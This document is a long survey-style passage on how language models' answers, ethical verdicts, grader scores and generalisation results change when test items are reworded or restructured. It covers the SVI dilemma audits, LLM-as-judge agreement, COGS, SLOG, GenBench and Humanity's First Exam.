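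The table gives another reason to doubt that complexity was the cause. Granite and Mistral gained more than any other models on MultiArith, where the problems they failed were slightly simpler than the ones they solved.

The rewrites sometimes changed more than syntax. One problem describes a family arriving at a circus, going to the ticket booth and asking the price before buying seven tickets. The rewritten version leaves out the booth and the question about the price. An annotator compared ten rewrites with their originals and judged that all ten kept the meaning, but the models had solved all ten of those rewrites. They failed most of the rewritten problems, so the sample is weak evidence about the quality of the rewrites they failed to solve.

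The experiment is good evidence that rewording some problems lets small models solve them after failing the original versions. It is weak evidence that syntax caused the failures, and it fits the small average losses that Kostić and colleagues measured when they changed only the syntax.

### More varied training data

Shaib and colleagues recommend training data with more varied syntax within each domain. They had not tested this remedy. According to Zewe, they want to study it and to extend their work to reasoning models, which their experiments did not include.

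Training can also weaken the link between a pattern and a response by pairing the pattern with more than one response. Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of questions about inventions. Adding examples that accepted true premises made the models less likely to reject true facts, as did removing examples that rejected false premises. With every mixture, the models still rejected over 90% of false premises.

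Evidence for adding more patterns comes from small models and artificial data. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) studied type diversity, the number of different ways a kind of phrase is built in the training data. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built the same way, from an article and a noun, while "a cat on a mat" is built another way. In one of their tests, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the model must then interpret them as subjects ("The pizza in the oven burned"). The model did better on this test when the training data included other ways to build noun phrases.

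Earlier studies found that Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, handle familiar words in new positions much better than familiar structures in new positions. Moisio and colleagues attribute this to training sets with many words but few structures. When they varied the diversity of both, it was as closely related to success with structures as with words.

More variety can slow learning. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained very small models on strings of symbols built from ten templates, with 100 "facts" (pairs of symbols) inserted. Each fact appeared equally often overall, but in anywhere from one to nine templates. Models that saw a fact in only one or two templates eventually recalled it perfectly in those templates. In other templates, they often failed to recall it however long they trained, unless every template put the facts in the same positions.

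Models trained with more templates per fact also learned to recall facts in unfamiliar templates, but they needed more training. After about 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate number of templates did best. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most varied data had caught up. A developer who added templates but stopped training early could wrongly conclude that adding them does not work.

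## Ethical verdicts and automated grades that shift with wording

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer key, unlike the factual benchmarks in the rewording studies, where a model that gives two different answers to one question is wrong at least once. Researchers can still check whether a model reaches the same verdict when a question is reworded, but the check works only if both versions are equivalent, which is hard to guarantee when one of them contains "not".

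*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tests 23 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a business that would be easy to break into. Each prompt gives the model a dilemma and one of four proposals, and the model answers "agree" or "disagree".

| Frame | Proposal | "Agree" counts as | "Disagree" counts as |
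| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | They should rob the store to pay for the surgery. | For the robbery | Against it |
| Negated | They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Against it | For the robbery |
| Goal | They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | For the robbery | Against it |
| Negated goal | They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | Against it | For the robbery |

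### The Syntactic Variation Index

The last two columns put all the answers on one scale, a step that Elkins and Chun call Logical Polarity Normalization. They collected 30 answers from each model to each proposal and calculated the share in favour of the action. The Syntactic Variation Index (SVI) for a dilemma is

SVI = highest share among the four frames − lowest share.

Here is the calculation for one model and one dilemma, with invented figures.

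| Frame | Agreed, out of 30 | For the robbery, out of 30 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 9 | 9 | 0.30 |
| Negated | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Goal | 12 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Negated goal | 6 | 24 | 0.80 |

The SVI is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, which Elkins and Chun class as high fragility. They call scores below 0.2 robust. A model scores 0 if it always favours the robbery or always opposes it. A model that answers "disagree" to every proposal scores the maximum of 1, because it counts as against the robbery in two frames and for it in the other two.

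Even a model that answered every question by coin toss would average an SVI of about 0.19, because chance alone will nearly always make the highest of four shares exceed the lowest.

### Results by type of model

The average SVI was 0.52. American and Chinese commercial models both averaged 0.36, and small open models averaged 0.81. Individual models ranged from a perfect 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B. But in a companion audit with the same dilemmas, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) measured 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash, or 0.07 after subtracting the variation expected by chance.

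Elkins and Chun attribute the gap between the groups to commercial developers' efforts at alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended. But all the open models were small (at most about 8 billion parameters), so the gap could also reflect size. Elkins and Chun found no significant correlation between size and SVI (−0.26, p = 0.36), but many commercial developers do not publish their models' sizes.

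Reasoning before answering seemed to help. With reasoning, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.23 for xAI's Grok 4.1 and from 0.39 to 0.32 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Elkins and Chun caution that the two versions of a model may differ in other ways, and that reasoning made some models less consistent on some dilemmas.

They also tested whether the inconsistency came from randomness in how models choose their words. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.7 to 0 raised the average SVI of the retested models from 0.67 to 0.80. They conclude that randomness had been hiding some of the fragility, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.875) and does not support that conclusion. The inconsistency did persist without randomness. The two averages are hard to compare, because at temperature 0 a model should give the same answer to a given proposal every time, so the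 SVI for each dilemma can only be 0 or 1.

### Trouble with "not", or with the question

The next table shows how often each group agreed with each kind of proposal, followed by the share of answers that counted as favouring the action.

| Frame | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 29% → 29% | 25% → 25% | 31% → 31% |
| Negated | 20% → 80% | 60% → 40% | 73% → 27% |
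| Goal | 46% → 46% | 34% → 34% | 34% → 34% |
| Negated goal | 3% → 97% | 39% → 61% | 51% → 49% |

Elkins and Chun write that the small models endorsed actions at rates of 80% to 97% even when asked whether someone should not take them. The raw answers are less alarming because these models disagreed with most proposals of every kind, and the scale counts "disagree" as support for the action when the proposal contains "not".

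The negated goal is the least convincing of the four frames, because someone who opposes the robbery might still disagree that the parents "should not save their daughter" and would then count as favouring the robbery. In the companion audit, Elkins and Chun accept that the two goal frames change more than polarity, and they no longer attribute the results from those frames to negation alone.

The first two frames are closer to opposites, though a person who thinks an action is permissible but not required can disagree with both "they should" and "they should not". Elkins and Chun had two annotators classify 198 responses from the companion audit, and only one response took that position. So if a model's verdict is stable, its rates of agreement with the two frames should add up to about 100%. In the first audit, they add up to 104% for the Chinese models, 85% for the American ones and 48%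 for the small open ones. The small models' verdicts are therefore unstable, while those of the commercial groups look fairly coherent on average.

Averages over many dilemmas can hide large errors on one of them. In the companion audit, American commercial models favoured the robbery 40% of the time in the positive frame and 98% in the negated one, where they agreed with "should not rob the store" only 2% of the time.

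Elkins and Chun suggest that models react to the words "rob the store" and ignore "not". A model that did so would agree with the robbery and its negation equally often. In the companion audit, the small open models agreed with the robbery 52% of the time but never agreed with its negation. In another dilemma, about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, they favoured firing 100% of the time in both frames. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but on their scale it means the models agreed with "should fire" and disagreed with "should not fire", which is consistent. Both results would fit a shortcut that links "not" with "disagree", like the one that links "not" with "contradiction" in inference data, but the audits did not test for this.

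Part of the effect comes from the answer format. The models had to fill in "agree" or "disagree" before writing their reasons, and in 13% of the classified responses the reasons contradicted the decision. Annotators found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as favouring the action did not favour it, and 25 of those 39 argued against it. Contradictions were most common in the small open models, appearing in 32% of their responses.

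Negation can also make a question sound leading. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for a yes, so it uses "Is it false that…?" instead.

Results from other moral questions suggest that more superficial changes in wording matter less. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts were comparatively robust to surface noise but highly sensitive to the point of view from which the conflict was told. Together, the audits are good evidence that small models handle "should not" badly in this format, but weak evidence that syntax in general changes ethical verdicts. Elkins and Chun leave tests of the passive voice for future work.

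### Graders with five wordings of one instruction

Developers also use LLMs to judge the output of other LLMs, because paying people to grade thousands of open-ended answers is slow and expensive. AMEGA, one of the three benchmarks that Kostić and colleagues reworded, uses an LLM grader. The grader receives an answer and a prompt describing what to look for. If its grades depend on how that prompt is worded, the benchmark scores calculated from them do too.

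Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five graders, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 12 datasets. They started from established grading prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives to each. With one prompt, the grader judges whether a response is "understandable", and with another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". People reviewed the new prompts to check that the task had not changed. In a separate check, three annotators rated how far each pair of prompts required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so they considered the prompts similar but not fully equivalent.

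### What Fleiss' kappa measures

Subasic and colleagues mainly report agreement as kappa, a family of statistics that discount the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, which here are the five wordings:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of rater pairs that give an item the same grade, averaged over items. Pₑ is the share expected if raters picked grades at random in the overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

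Suppose each item gets a yes/no grade under each of five wordings. On half the items all five grades agree, and on the other half they split four to one. A four-to-one split contains 10 pairs, 6 of which match, so the observed agreement is P = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. If yes and no are equally common overall, the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.6. If 90% of the grades are yes, Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. The grades disagree equally often in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second because more agreement is expected by chance when one grade is very common.

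### How far agreement fell

| Comparison | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Same prompt five times, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
| Same prompt five times, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Five wordings, temperature near 0, average over graders and tasks | 0.40 |
| Five wordings, headline figure | 0.24 |
| People given the different wordings | 0.80 |

In the headline result, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.24. When the results are broken down by grader and task, the average is 0.40. The 0.24 may include disagreement between different graders, which rewording did not cause. The human figure comes from ten annotators, and Subasic and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so it may not be directly comparable.

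The second row matters most for anyone who uses these graders. Repeating an identical prompt at an ordinary temperature gave about as little agreement as rewording the prompt at a temperature near zero. Many grades are probably such close calls that any small disturbance, such as a new phrase or a random choice of token, can change them.

Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when graders checked whether an answer was supported by supplied evidence. It was 0.47 for whether an answer was correct and 0.31 for whether a response was understandable. The last figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because if nearly all the responses were understandable, kappa would be low even with few disagreements, as in the example above. On yes/no tasks in general, the original prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of wordings 94.7% of the time.

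Some of the new prompts also changed the instructions. The original prompt for grading general quality from 1 to 10 lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One alternative lists accuracy and completeness, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A creative but incomplete answer could deserve different grades under these prompts, and agreement on this task was only 0.28.

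### A stricter measurement

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used more similar wordings in *JudgeSense*. One pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. They gave 25 graders 880 items in two wordings. They also repeated one wording unchanged to measure how often each grader disagreed with itself, and subtracted that from the disagreement between wordings.

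Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, by about 6 when they judged whether a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 when they chose the more relevant passage or the better response. Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided to treat drops of at least 2 points as important. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, only the first two drops were clearly above that threshold.

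They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated the disagreement for every grader. The ethics audit had the same hazard.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent prompts for directly comparing responses led to different preferences in 5 of 20 cases, after 20 trials with each prompt. That is a large share, but the sample was only ten questions and two graders.

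### From single grades to benchmark scores

As with reworded questions, grades that go up can offset grades that go down, so a system's score may hardly change. Unstable grades can therefore leave leaderboard rankings unchanged, though they can also change the order of systems with close scores.

Subasic and colleagues ranked four models using five wordings of the grading prompt. On one set of everyday dialogues, graded for general quality, the order never changed. On SQuAD questions graded for correctness, Kendall's τ averaged 0.18, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Yet individual grades were more consistent for correctness than for general quality. The SQuAD rankings probably shifted because the four models were nearly tied and each had answered only 100 questions, so a few changed grades were enough to reorder them.

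The grader's agreement with people was also stable on average. On three datasets with public human grades, its grades had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.49 with the human ones under the original prompt, and at most 0.02 higher under the best alternative. A developer who checked only this correlation would not notice that individual grades depended on the wording.

### Combining several wordings

Averaging the grades from all five wordings raised the correlation with human grades to about 0.54 on all three datasets. Keeping only the grades that more than half of the wordings agreed on raised it further, to between 0.55 and 0.63. But that rule discards items without a majority grade, which happened 41% of the time on tasks with more than two possible grades. When Subasic and colleagues put those items back, using their average grade, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which was better than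 plain averaging on one dataset and slightly worse on the other two.

Grading an item with five wordings costs five times as much as grading it with one. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict which items needed grading more than once. This cut the average from five calls per item to about two and recovered 86% of the majority decisions.

They did not test whether asking the same prompt five times at a higher temperature would work as well. Some of the improvement may come from having five grades instead of one, regardless of how the prompts are worded.

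### Questionnaire scores that hardly moved

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. It has 18 statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring", each rated from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each model answered the whole questionnaire ten times in the original wording and ten times in a paraphrase.

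The 32 average scores, one for each of eight models on each of four scales, correlated at 0.99 between the two versions and differed by 0.15 points on average. The correlation is high partly because the models scored much lower on some scales than on others, so the average difference is more useful, and it is still small on a five-point range.

The paraphrases were mild. For example, "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place" became "Taken overall, the world is a dangerous place", a much smaller change than adding "not" to a proposal or naming new grading criteria.

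Averaging would hide larger shifts in individual answers, because each scale combines between 5 and 15 statements. If rewording moves a model's answer to each statement by about half a point, up or down at random, most of these movements cancel on a six-statement scale, and the average changes by only about 0.16. The published comparison covers the scale averages, so the individual answers could have shifted by this much.

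The questionnaire also cancels some errors by design. Three of the six statements on the "safe" scale describe a safe world and three describe a dangerous or worsening one, and the researchers reverse the scores of the second three before averaging. A model that answered "disagree" to everything would get 1 on three statements and 4 on the others, averaging 2.5 in both versions. It would look perfectly stable, but the same habit gives the maximum SVI in the ethics audit. The paraphrases kept the direction of every statement, so the comparison does not show how models respond when a statement is turned into its opposite.

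Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured how often individual answers changed on a separate survey of 42 questions about topics such as free will and morality. When they shuffled only the order of the options, a model chose a different set of options 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

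## GenBench, a shared collection of generalisation tests

Researchers who study generalisation mostly build their own tests and choose their own terms, so results such as a score on HANS and a drop in score after rewording are hard to compare. The GenBench workshop, held in 2023 and 2024, was meant to give the field a shared vocabulary and set of tests.

The *Workshop on New Forms of Generalization in Deep Learning*, held at the NLP conference NAACL in June 2018, links GenBench to the 2017 Build It, Break It contest. Its announcement cites an online demo that predicted, with 92% confidence, that "John killed Mary" entails "Mary killed John". A year later, HANS tested the same kind of swap on 1,000 items. The workshop's organisers blamed the benchmarks more than the systems, because systems could pass them without generalising. They described their goals as similar in spirit to the contest's,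 but wanted to go beyond finding weaknesses. They asked for large-scale tests and for training methods that make models generalise. Two members of the programme committee, Ryan Cotterell and Christos Christodoulopoulos, later helped to organise GenBench.

GenBench met at EMNLP, another large NLP conference, in Singapore in December 2023. The organisers wanted to bring together experts from different communities to discuss generalisation, and to set up a shared platform with a leaderboard of tests that many groups had written and chosen. Linzen's 2020 idea for a "Generalization Leaderboard" was similar, but it would also have required every entrant to train on the same text.

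### Five ways to describe a test

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) introduced the common vocabulary in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They describe every test on five axes: motivation, type, shift, source and locus.

Motivation is the reason for running the test. A researcher may want to know where a model can be deployed (practical), whether it generalises as people do (cognitive), whether it has learned the intended task (intrinsic), or whether it works fairly for different groups of people (fairness).

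The type of generalisation describes what a model must carry over from training. There are six types. Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine known parts in new ways, structural generalisation is the ability to handle grammatical forms, and three more types cover other tasks, languages and subject domains. The sixth, robustness, is the ability to do without the accidental patterns of the training set. Hupkes and colleagues use "structural" only for tests of grammatical form, which would include BLiMP. If a model has to work out the meaning of an unfamiliar structure, they call the test compositional, even if its makers call it structural.

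Shift is the mathematical relation between the training data and the test data. If x is an input and y is an answer, the probability of the pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x),

where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y | x) is the probability of that answer given the input. In a covariate shift only p(x) changes, so the test has different sentences but any particular sentence keeps its answer. In a label shift only p(y | x) changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but may be praise for mascara. In a full shift both change. Hupkes and colleagues also have a label for "assumed" shifts, where researchers say that the test data differ from the training data but have not checked.

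The source is where the difference between the two datasets comes from. The difference may arise naturally, as between news and fiction, or researchers may create it by artificially splitting a natural collection of text, for example by sentence length. They may also generate one or both datasets.

The locus is the pair of stages whose data differ. A model with a single training stage can only have a shift between training and test. BERT is pretrained and then fine-tuned, so the shift can occur in more than one place. An LLM tested by prompting goes straight from pretraining to the test.

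The next table classifies HANS and COGS, a 2020 test in which a model translates English sentences into logical notation.

| Axis | HANS, with BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | COGS, with models trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | Intrinsic | Cognitive |
| Type | Robustness | Compositional |
| Shift | Covariate | Covariate |
| Source | Generated test, natural training data | Both generated |
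| Locus | Between fine-tuning data and test | Between training data and test |

Hupkes and colleagues classify the two tests by type, shift and source, and the other entries follow from their definitions. McCoy and colleagues built HANS to find out whether models were right for the wrong reasons, and Kim and Linzen justify COGS by what human speakers can do.

These entries describe an experiment, so the same dataset can have different entries in another experiment. When GPT-4 answers HANS items from a prompt, the locus is between pretraining and test. The shift is only assumed, because OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on.

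Hupkes and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 619 experiments from 449 papers. More than 30% concerned new domains, only 3% were motivated by fairness, and structural and cross-lingual tests were the rarest types. More than a fifth of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or fully generated data, so it is doubtful how far their conclusions apply to products. These shares are rough because the team found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for forms of the word "generalise".

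### COGS and the cat on the mat

Researchers who generate all the data themselves can be certain what a model trained from scratch has seen. For *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) wrote a grammar that produces English sentences with their logical forms, which record who did what. They trained models on 24,155 examples, then tested them on 21 kinds of sentence that the training set lacked, with 1,000 items of each kind.

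In 18 of the 21 kinds, a familiar structure contains a word the model has not seen in that position. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses this as "smart template filling".

The other three kinds need a new structure. Two of them nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence does. The third concerns phrases such as "on the plate", which follow only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but subjects in the test, as in "A cat on the mat froze". COGS numbers the words from 0, so "cat" is x1, "mat" is x4 and "froze" is x5. The correct output has four parts.

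| Part of the logical form | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *mat(x4) | There is a particular mat (the star stands for "the"). |
| cat(x1) | There is a cat. |
| cat.nmod.on(x1, x4) | The cat is on the mat. |
| freeze.theme(x5, x1) | The cat is what froze. |

A model that takes the noun next to the verb as its subject will output freeze.theme(x5, x4), which means the mat froze. Transformers often make this mistake.

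Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer and two versions of the LSTM, an older type of network. All three scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds. On the 21 unfamiliar kinds, the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%. Almost all of those correct answers were on sentences that put words in new positions. On the three kinds with new structures, accuracy was zero or close to it. A Transformer five times as large did no better. When the sentences were too deeply nested, 90% of the errors came from ending the output too early.

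The overall COGS score can hide this failure, since a model that gets every new word right and every new structure wrong scores 86%. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) lists the best published results at that time. A Transformer trained from scratch had risen from 35% to 81% overall but still scored 0% on the new structures. T5 scored 83% overall and 3% on the new structures.

Part of the rise came from better experiments. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) cites research showing that the original settings had underestimated the models. *ReCOGS* (2023) objects more fundamentally that COGS is supposed to test meaning but scores models on a particular notation, whose incidental details strongly affect the results. For instance, the notation numbers words by position, and a phrase like "on the plate" comes late in every COGS training sentence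 that has one, so a model never sees such a phrase attached to a word with a low number. It could fail on "A cat on the mat froze" because of the numbering, even if it had no trouble with the structure.

### SLOG, with 17 new structures

Li and colleagues, including Kim and Linzen, built SLOG to test only structures. It has 17 kinds of unfamiliar structure, three of them from COGS, with 1,000 items each. They dealt with the numbering problem by adding 200 standalone phrases, such as "the cat on the table", to the training set. Their scoring also ignores the order of the parts and the numbers given to the variables.

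A Transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, T5 scored 40.6%, and the first version of Meta's LLaMA language model scored 40.1%. The AM-Parser, which uses a neural network to label the words and hand-written rules to combine them, scored 70.8%. The next table shows how accuracy varied with the position of one phrase.

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
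| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

In the last two sentences, "the mat" comes between the verb and a noun that belongs with it, and every model did worse on these than on the first two. GPT-2 had a similar weakness on subject-verb agreement in BLiMP. But distance cannot be the only cause, because the Transformer trained from scratch also failed on most sentences of the second kind, where nothing separates the verb from its nouns.

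Deeply nested sentences are also long, so Li and colleagues tried to separate depth from length. They trained the models on sentences with up to two levels of nesting or exactly four, then tested them on three. LLaMA scored 98.9% on three levels of prepositional phrases ("the cat on the mat on the floor in the office") but only 50.7% on three levels of centre embedding ("the dress that the store that the woman that Mike knew liked sold"). The Transformer trained from scratch scored 98.7% and 0% on the same two tests. These test sentences were shallower than some in the training set, so some structures are hard for reasons other than length. Length also matters, since none of the three Transformers produced a correct answer longer than the longest one in training.

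A system with built-in rules can still fail. The AM-Parser failed on every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" because the version Li and colleagues used cannot represent links between words that cross in this way.

SLOG is still in use, and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls it the standard test of its kind. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, reports 67.3% for a small system that learns its own rules for combining phrases. The system scored 100% on 11 of the 17 kinds. On another kind, questions with long noun phrases, it scored 41.4%. It got 414 items right and the other 586 wrong, and all 586 asked about the object of an active verb.

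The LLM in Wei's comparison is the 2023 LLaMA, with scores taken from Li and colleagues, so the 40% is a poor guide to how current LLMs perform.

### What the benchmarking task asked for

GenBench meant to build its shared collection through a "collaborative benchmarking task". Each entry in 2023 consisted of a test and a paper that explained the test's purpose and reported results for a few models. The test could be a new dataset, a new way of splitting an old one into training and test sets, or a task for LLMs to do from a prompt. Entrants also had to supply a configuration file or code specifying where to find the data, how to prepare a model and how to score it, so that other people could run the test. This removed much of the guesswork that breakers had faced in the 2017 contest.

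Reviewing was double-blind. GenBench (2023) accepted seven full papers for the task, alongside 11 in its main track and six extended abstracts. The organisers planned to put the best tests on a leaderboard called GenBench 1.0 and then run them on a range of models.

Little of this concerned sentence structure. Of the four tests selected for short talks, one was about searching computer code, one about hate speech and one about whether models give the same facts in different languages. The code and cross-language tests won the workshop's two prizes.

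The fourth, on syntax in translation, appears in *Proceedings of the 1st GenBench Workshop on (Benchmarking) Generalisation in NLP* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2023). Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo automatically divided Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament debates, so that the grammatical links between words are distributed differently in the training and test sets. For example, "approve" and "budget" might both occur in training, but "budget" might be the object of "approve" only in the test. A translation system would then have been trained on both words but not on that link between them. The method uses real sentences, costs little and works for other languages.

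It is also a weaker kind of novelty than in COGS. Kim and Linzen had objected to an earlier test of this sort, which matched the words in the training and test sets but made their combinations differ, because such a split may not correspond to any difference a linguist would recognise. In COGS, by contrast, the tested combinations never occur in training.

Merlo, Jiang and colleagues adapted a kind of visual intelligence test in which people work out the rules behind a sequence of images. In their language version, a model has to find the grammatical rules behind each problem. They made two datasets, one on subject-verb agreement in French and one on English verbs that allow more than one sentence pattern. The wrong answers contain specific, planned errors, so a model's choice can show which part of the structure the model got wrong. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld used 18,360 prompts to test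 quantifiers, which were among the harder phenomena in BLiMP. They found that quantifiers could be difficult for Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which were small even in 2023.

### The 2024 round

The organisers redesigned the task around LLMs for the second workshop, held in Miami in November 2024. In 2023, entrants could create a shift by choosing the training set. That is rarely possible with an LLM, because almost nobody can afford to retrain one on different text.

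GenBench therefore fixed the training text and asked entrants to change the test. It named three public collections of training text (C4, RedPajama-Data-1T and Dolma) and three benchmarks (MMLU; HumanEval, which tests programming; and SiQA, which tests social common sense). Entrants had to devise a way of measuring how far a benchmark differs from one of the collections, then produce a version of at least 200 items that differs more. They could search the collections with a public tool.

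An entrant interested in syntax could, for example, have counted how often the sentence patterns of MMLU questions occur in Dolma, then reworded the questions to use rarer patterns. This would have filled a gap in the later experiment by Kostić and colleagues, who changed the syntax of MMLU questions but did not report whether the new structures were less common in training text than the old ones. Frequency matters because there is no reason to expect a model trained on millions of passive sentences to find a question harder in the passive.

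The organisers also suggested that entrants report scores for models trained on the chosen collection. In their call for papers, they said that if they received enough good tests, they would combine the results in a joint paper with the entrants as co-authors.

### Two rounds and no clear successor

The workshop series seems to have stopped after 2024. In January 2026, the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, listed only the 2023 and 2024 proceedings on its page for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)*. The 2024 volume had 14 papers, somewhat fewer than the 2023 volume. The 2024 announcements repeat the aim of a shared platform but don't mention the GenBench 1.0 leaderboard or any results from the larger-scale testing planned the year before.

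There is little sign that researchers adopted the tests as a set. When Kostić and colleagues wanted versions of MMLU with different wording, they made their own. SLOG, which a single group made in the same year as the first workshop, has been adopted more widely. This may be partly because SLOG had an established predecessor and addresses one narrow question, while the GenBench tests ranged from computer code to hate speech.

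The workshops had more visible influence through individual papers. The criticism that BLiMP's sentences lack structural diversity comes from a paper presented at the first workshop. Researchers also used the taxonomy, including the makers of the prize-winning code test, who designed the test around the taxonomy's five axes.

### What counts as unseen

COGS and SLOG depend on knowing what the training set leaves out, and people can get this wrong even when the data is public. Wei and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* both state that SLOG's training set is the same as that of COGS and has no relative clauses or questions. But Li and colleagues report adding thousands of sentences, including "Noah saw the cat that froze" and "What did Emma see?", and leaving out only certain uses of these structures. Wei explains the 586 failures by saying that training never shows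 a verb whose object has moved to the front of a question, but "What did Emma see?" contains one.

Pretraining makes the list much harder to draw up. LLaMA scored 28.9% on subjects like "a cat on a mat", while the Transformer trained from scratch scored zero. LLaMA may be better at generalising, but it had also been trained on a great deal of English, in which such subjects are common. The structure was missing only from SLOG's own training set, so LLaMA's task was to write a familiar structure in an unfamiliar notation. Li and colleagues accept that they cannot tell the two explanations apart. They suggest that very deep centre embedding may still be new to a pretrained model, since more than three levels are very rare in real text. All three Transformers scored 0% on sentences with five or more levels, which most people could not follow either.

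When a developer does not disclose the training data, outsiders cannot draw up the list. Hupkes and colleagues found that the share of studies with an assumed shift had grown over the previous five years, mostly among those that tested pretrained models directly. They call this a step in the wrong direction. Anna Rogers, an NLP researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, argued in a talk at the first GenBench that nobody had established that LLMs have "emergent" abilities, meaning abilities they were not trained for, and that the field lacked the methods to find out.

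Each way around the problem gives something up:

- **Removing a structure from the training text** and training a new model gives a definite answer, but the cost limits it to small models.
- **Writing items from recent text**, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, ensures that the wording is new. The sentence structures will mostly be old.
- **Searching public training text**, as in the 2024 task, works for models trained on that text and not for closed ones such as GPT-4. It is also easier to search for a string of words than for a structure, which requires parsing the text and deciding how alike two structures must be to count as the same.

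Hupkes and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from experiments on people, whose past reading is also unknown. Psychologists often test grammar with invented words, because they can be nearly certain that a participant has never inflected them. That assumption is less safe with an LLM, because its training data may include the published experiments and their invented words.

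## Humanity's First Exam, which scores families of similar questions

Keeping test questions secret is another way to stop models from training on them. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 new questions, and published only 112 of them. It is meant to measure whether models get easy questions right every time, including when the question changes slightly. The name contrasts with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

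The questions form 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. In one published example, a model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Images appear in 79 families, and the other 57 are text only.

### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise. From a trial set of 500 prompts, the researchers found that these areas were too broad, because one prompt often needed several skills. They divided the areas into 23 narrower skills, 20 of which are in the final benchmark.

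They then wrote new seed questions, each testing a single skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. 321 seeds met these conditions.

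Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that every seed in the final set had correct answers from at least three of four human raters, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Together, these results imply that about 50 of the 136 seeds each had one wrong answer, so people still make mistakes on questions that most of them can answer.

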